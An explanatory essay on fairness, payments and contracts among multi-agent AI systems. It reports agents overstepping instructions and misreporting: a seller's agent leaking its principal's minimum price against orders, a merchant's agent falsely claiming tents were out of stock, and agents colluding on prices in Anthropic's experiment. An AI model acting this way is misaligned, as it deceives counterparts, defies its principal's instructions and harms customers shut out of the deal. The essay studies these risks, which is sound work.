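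When α was above 1, training became unstable, and with one of the two methods the number of apples eaten in Cleanup sometimes dropped sharply. At high α, nearly all the weight falls on the agent that is doing worst. If that agent gets stuck, its erratic results drive every agent's training. It is therefore hard to train agents to maximize the minimum reward.

An older approach changes what each agent wants. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a version that subtracts one penalty from an agent's reward when others have more than it does and another when they have less. Each penalty is a weight times the average gap. The first agent is ahead of the other two by an average of 5.5 in plan A and 3 in plan B. That agent prefers B only if the weight on being ahead exceeds 0.8. With a weight above 1, an agent that is ahead of all the others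 would raise its adjusted reward by destroying some of its own payoff, which helps nobody. Destroying payoff never raises the product or the minimum.

### Paying for restraint

A fair objective requires a designer who can set every agent's reward. Agents with different owners have no such designer, but they can pay one another. Suppose only one agent can take in the taking game, and taking gains it g = 2 and harms the other by h = 5. If the other agent pays it 3 to refrain, the first agent gets 3 instead of 2, and the payer loses 3 instead of 5. Any payment between g and h stops the taking and leaves both agents better off. Unlike the threat of retaliation, payment works even if the two never meet again.

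If g is larger than h, no such payment exists, because the victim would pay at most h. Payments therefore prevent taking only when the victim would lose more than the taker would gain. This is the core of the Coase theorem, by which parties who can bargain freely and have clear rights will reach the highest total, whoever holds the rights. But who holds them determines who pays. If the first agent has a right to take, the second must pay it not to. If the second has a right to keep what it has, the first would have to offer at least 5 for permission to gain 2, so it won't make the offer.

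The two arrangements have the same total but divide it very differently. The agent that buys restraint for 3 is better off than if the other had taken from it, but worse off than if it had been safe from the start. According to *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), agents that learn by trial and error may be unable to reach the highest total without property rights, because they ignore the harm they do to others, but suitable payments can restore that total.

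One objection is that payment invites threats. An agent that earns 3 for leaving its neighbour alone has a reason to acquire the means to do harm, and to look as if it intends to. It could even demand payment for not doing something that would bring it no gain. Paying also gets expensive when several agents could take the same thing. If three thieves could each strip the same house of its pipes, the owner would have to pay each of them at least 2, or 6 in total, to prevent a loss of 5.

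### Binding contracts

A contract can partly overcome this objection if the agents sign it before anyone makes a threat and it penalizes taking instead of rewarding restraint. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies such contracts between reinforcement-learning agents. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the rule changes the reward they get for each action.

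Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. This is the taking game with g = 1 and h = 2, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
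| First defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and both have reason to sign because they expect −1 instead of −2. Any fine above g would work, but one above h would be unwise, because a player would then gain from being attacked and might try to provoke it.

Letting agents give each other reward does not have this effect by itself, because a selfish agent that has already benefited from another's cooperation has no reason to give anything in return. Agreements that only commit agents to actions do not always help either, because nobody agrees to clean the river for nothing. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) adds that such agreements can be burdensome to write, as they may have to specify what everyone must do in every situation.

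Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in a larger prisoner's dilemma where each of n agents gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. With two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation, with total rewards of 4, 16 and 64. The equilibrium without contracts gives totals of 2, 4 and 8. Agents that trained selfishly, or that could only give gifts, got much lower totals.

The contracts also worked in a traffic simulation that involves a real sacrifice. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars on the way to a merge. Each moment of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and 1 for a car. Without payments, the cars can only lose by letting the ambulance through, so an agreement that covered only driving would not suit everyone. The contract let the ambulance pay cars that stayed behind it and charge those that got ahead, and total welfare rose well above what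 selfish agents achieved.

In harder games, agents often did badly if they had to learn how to act while also learning which contracts to offer. Their total reward improved when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned to propose and accept them. Contracts did not help in a two-agent version of Harvest, where the agents had so much space that they rarely got in each other's way.

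Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that if agents see everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. Their definition of equilibrium excludes threats that an agent would not carry out, so it rules out some of the extortion by assumption.

The theorem does not imply that agents will share the gains equally. A proposer can demand a fee for signing, and the others will accept anything no worse than having no contract. In the two-way taking game with g = 2 and h = 5, both agents get −3 without a contract. One can propose a ban on taking together with a fee of 3. The other then gets −3, the same as without a contract, and the proposer gets 3, which is more than the 2 it would get as the only taker. The contract stops the waste, but the proposer gets all the benefit. Maximising Nash's product would instead give each agent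 0, because the product of their gains over −3 is largest when those gains are equal.

Simply letting several agents make proposals in turn does not help either. Christoffersen and colleagues show that an agent can then use an early contract to improve its position before the next proposal, so the group may miss the highest total welfare. They suggest that designers who want fair results limit the size of transfers, though this might reduce welfare. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* describes a more encouraging result from 2025, in which contracts met fairness constraints among unequal agents while total welfare stayed high. But language models that bargained with one another in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) did poorly when their situations differed.

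In the experiments, nobody could break a contract, because the software changed the rewards automatically. Elsewhere, somebody has to notice the violation and collect the fine. If one violation in ten is detected, the fine must exceed 20 to deter a gain of 2. The Australian report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A contract between agents can rely on an enforcer in the first two, but in open environments the agents would have to arrange one themselves.

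### Agreements at an outsider's expense

A contract protects only the people who have to agree to it. Suppose four shops buy a product at 10 and sell it to 100 customers, who each buy one from the cheapest shop and split equally between shops when prices are the same. If all four charge 14, each earns 100. A shop that cut its price to 13.90 would win every customer and earn 390, so the others would have to follow, and competition would drive the price down towards 10. If the shops agree to stay at 14, all four are better off, but the customers, who have no part in the agreement, pay 400 more in total than they would at 10.

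Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind, with identical wholesale prices and instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, when one pointed out that a price war would only reduce everyone's margins and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

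Anthropic says that collusion continued after it removed every direct channel, because the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This is weaker evidence because identical shops in fierce competition would also charge the same price, just above 10, and Anthropic does not say what the matching prices were. But *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sellers without a channel can drift into keeping prices high.

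Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern among agents competing for cheap computing time. Agents could pay a fee to secure their place in the queue, and two of them could end up speeding each other through while the rest waited, paid more or left jobs unfinished. Telling agents to behave fairly or not to collude was often not enough if the rules still made collusion profitable. They suggest building protection into the environment, for example through audits or rules that reward honest reporting.

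As with the petrol stations, whether the shops' agreement is good for the group depends on who belongs to it. If only the shops count, the agreement raises the sum, the product and the minimum. If customers count too, the sum falls only when some of them stop buying.

### Agents that give away their principals' interests

A principal can also become the outsider in a deal that its own agent makes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could communicate only by messages. In some of the failures, agents seemed to be generous at their principals' expense.

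In a negotiation over a commercial lease, a seller's agent told the buyer's agent the lowest price its principal would have accepted, $350,000, although it had been expressly told not to. The two agents were only confirming terms they had already agreed on, so the leak probably didn't harm that deal, but it would weaken the seller in the next one.

Another agent had to buy eight tents for a customer. The merchant's agent claimed that only two were left and that more would take 18 days, although the warehouse had 40. The buyer's agent noticed that this contradicted a public list of warehouse shipments and asked about it, but then accepted the answer and gave up. The customer got no tents and the merchant lost a sale, so both did worse than they would have in an honest transaction.

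A third agent, selling software, checked that an offer of $17,400 was above its $16,000 minimum and accepted at once, although its files listed a further term that would have brought its principal more. Such losses were common in the contract negotiations. For 73 of 175 valid agreements, another possible contract would have left at least one party better off and no party worse off.

Most of these cases are mistakes rather than sacrifices, since the agents had no other interest to serve. But the principal loses the same amount either way, and an overall score can hide the loss. The final lease passed every check. A separate $24,000 settlement also passed all ten of its checks, even though a supplier's agent had revealed confidential findings to the client. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* therefore recommends judging each agent separately against its own principal's instructions.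 The study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because software did much of the sorting and the scenarios were designed to expose failures.

It also found less spontaneous collusion than Anthropic did. Agents buying cars for different customers colluded only when their instructions encouraged it. Even then, two Claude models refused, and one explained that the proposal amounted to bid rigging. Other models agreed to let one buyer negotiate while the rest held back their offers. The results may differ because Anthropic's sellers set prices over several rounds and could see the benefit of a high price, whereas the car buyers were openly invited to rig a market.

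The rules of the exchange sometimes protected principals better than the agents did. In sealed-bid auctions, the software gave the item to the highest authorised bidder, so buyers that tried to deceive the others still lost to honest buyers that bid their full limit, whether or not any agent detected the deception.

### When no plan meets every minimum

A group can also guarantee each member a minimum share and choose the plan with the highest total among those that meet the guarantee. Of the three plans at the start, the group would choose plan A with a guarantee of up to 1, plan B with one above 1 and up to 4, and plan C with one above 4 and up to 7. This rule limits what the majority can take from one member while still favoring a higher total.

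With a guarantee of 8, no plan qualifies, so the group needs another rule to choose among them. The possible rules lead to different choices. Meeting the guarantee for as many agents as possible selects plan A or B, which each give two agents their 8, while plan C gives it to none. Minimizing the total shortfall selects plan C, which falls short by 3 units, against 4 for B and 7 for A. In the fishery's fatal setting, equal shares would have given each of the five agents 5.6 of the 7 fish it needed, while meeting as many needs as possible meant removing an agent.

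The product and the minimum have a similar problem when one member must get nothing. Payoffs of 10, 10 and 0 and payoffs of 1, 1 and 0 both have a product and a minimum of 0, although the first outcome is clearly better. Comparing the second-worst-off agents when the worst-off are tied fixes this for the minimum. But if any of the three agents could be the one that gets nothing while the other two get 10, every rule discussed here gives all three possible outcomes the same score. The group then has to choose the victim by something other than payoffs, such as a lottery.
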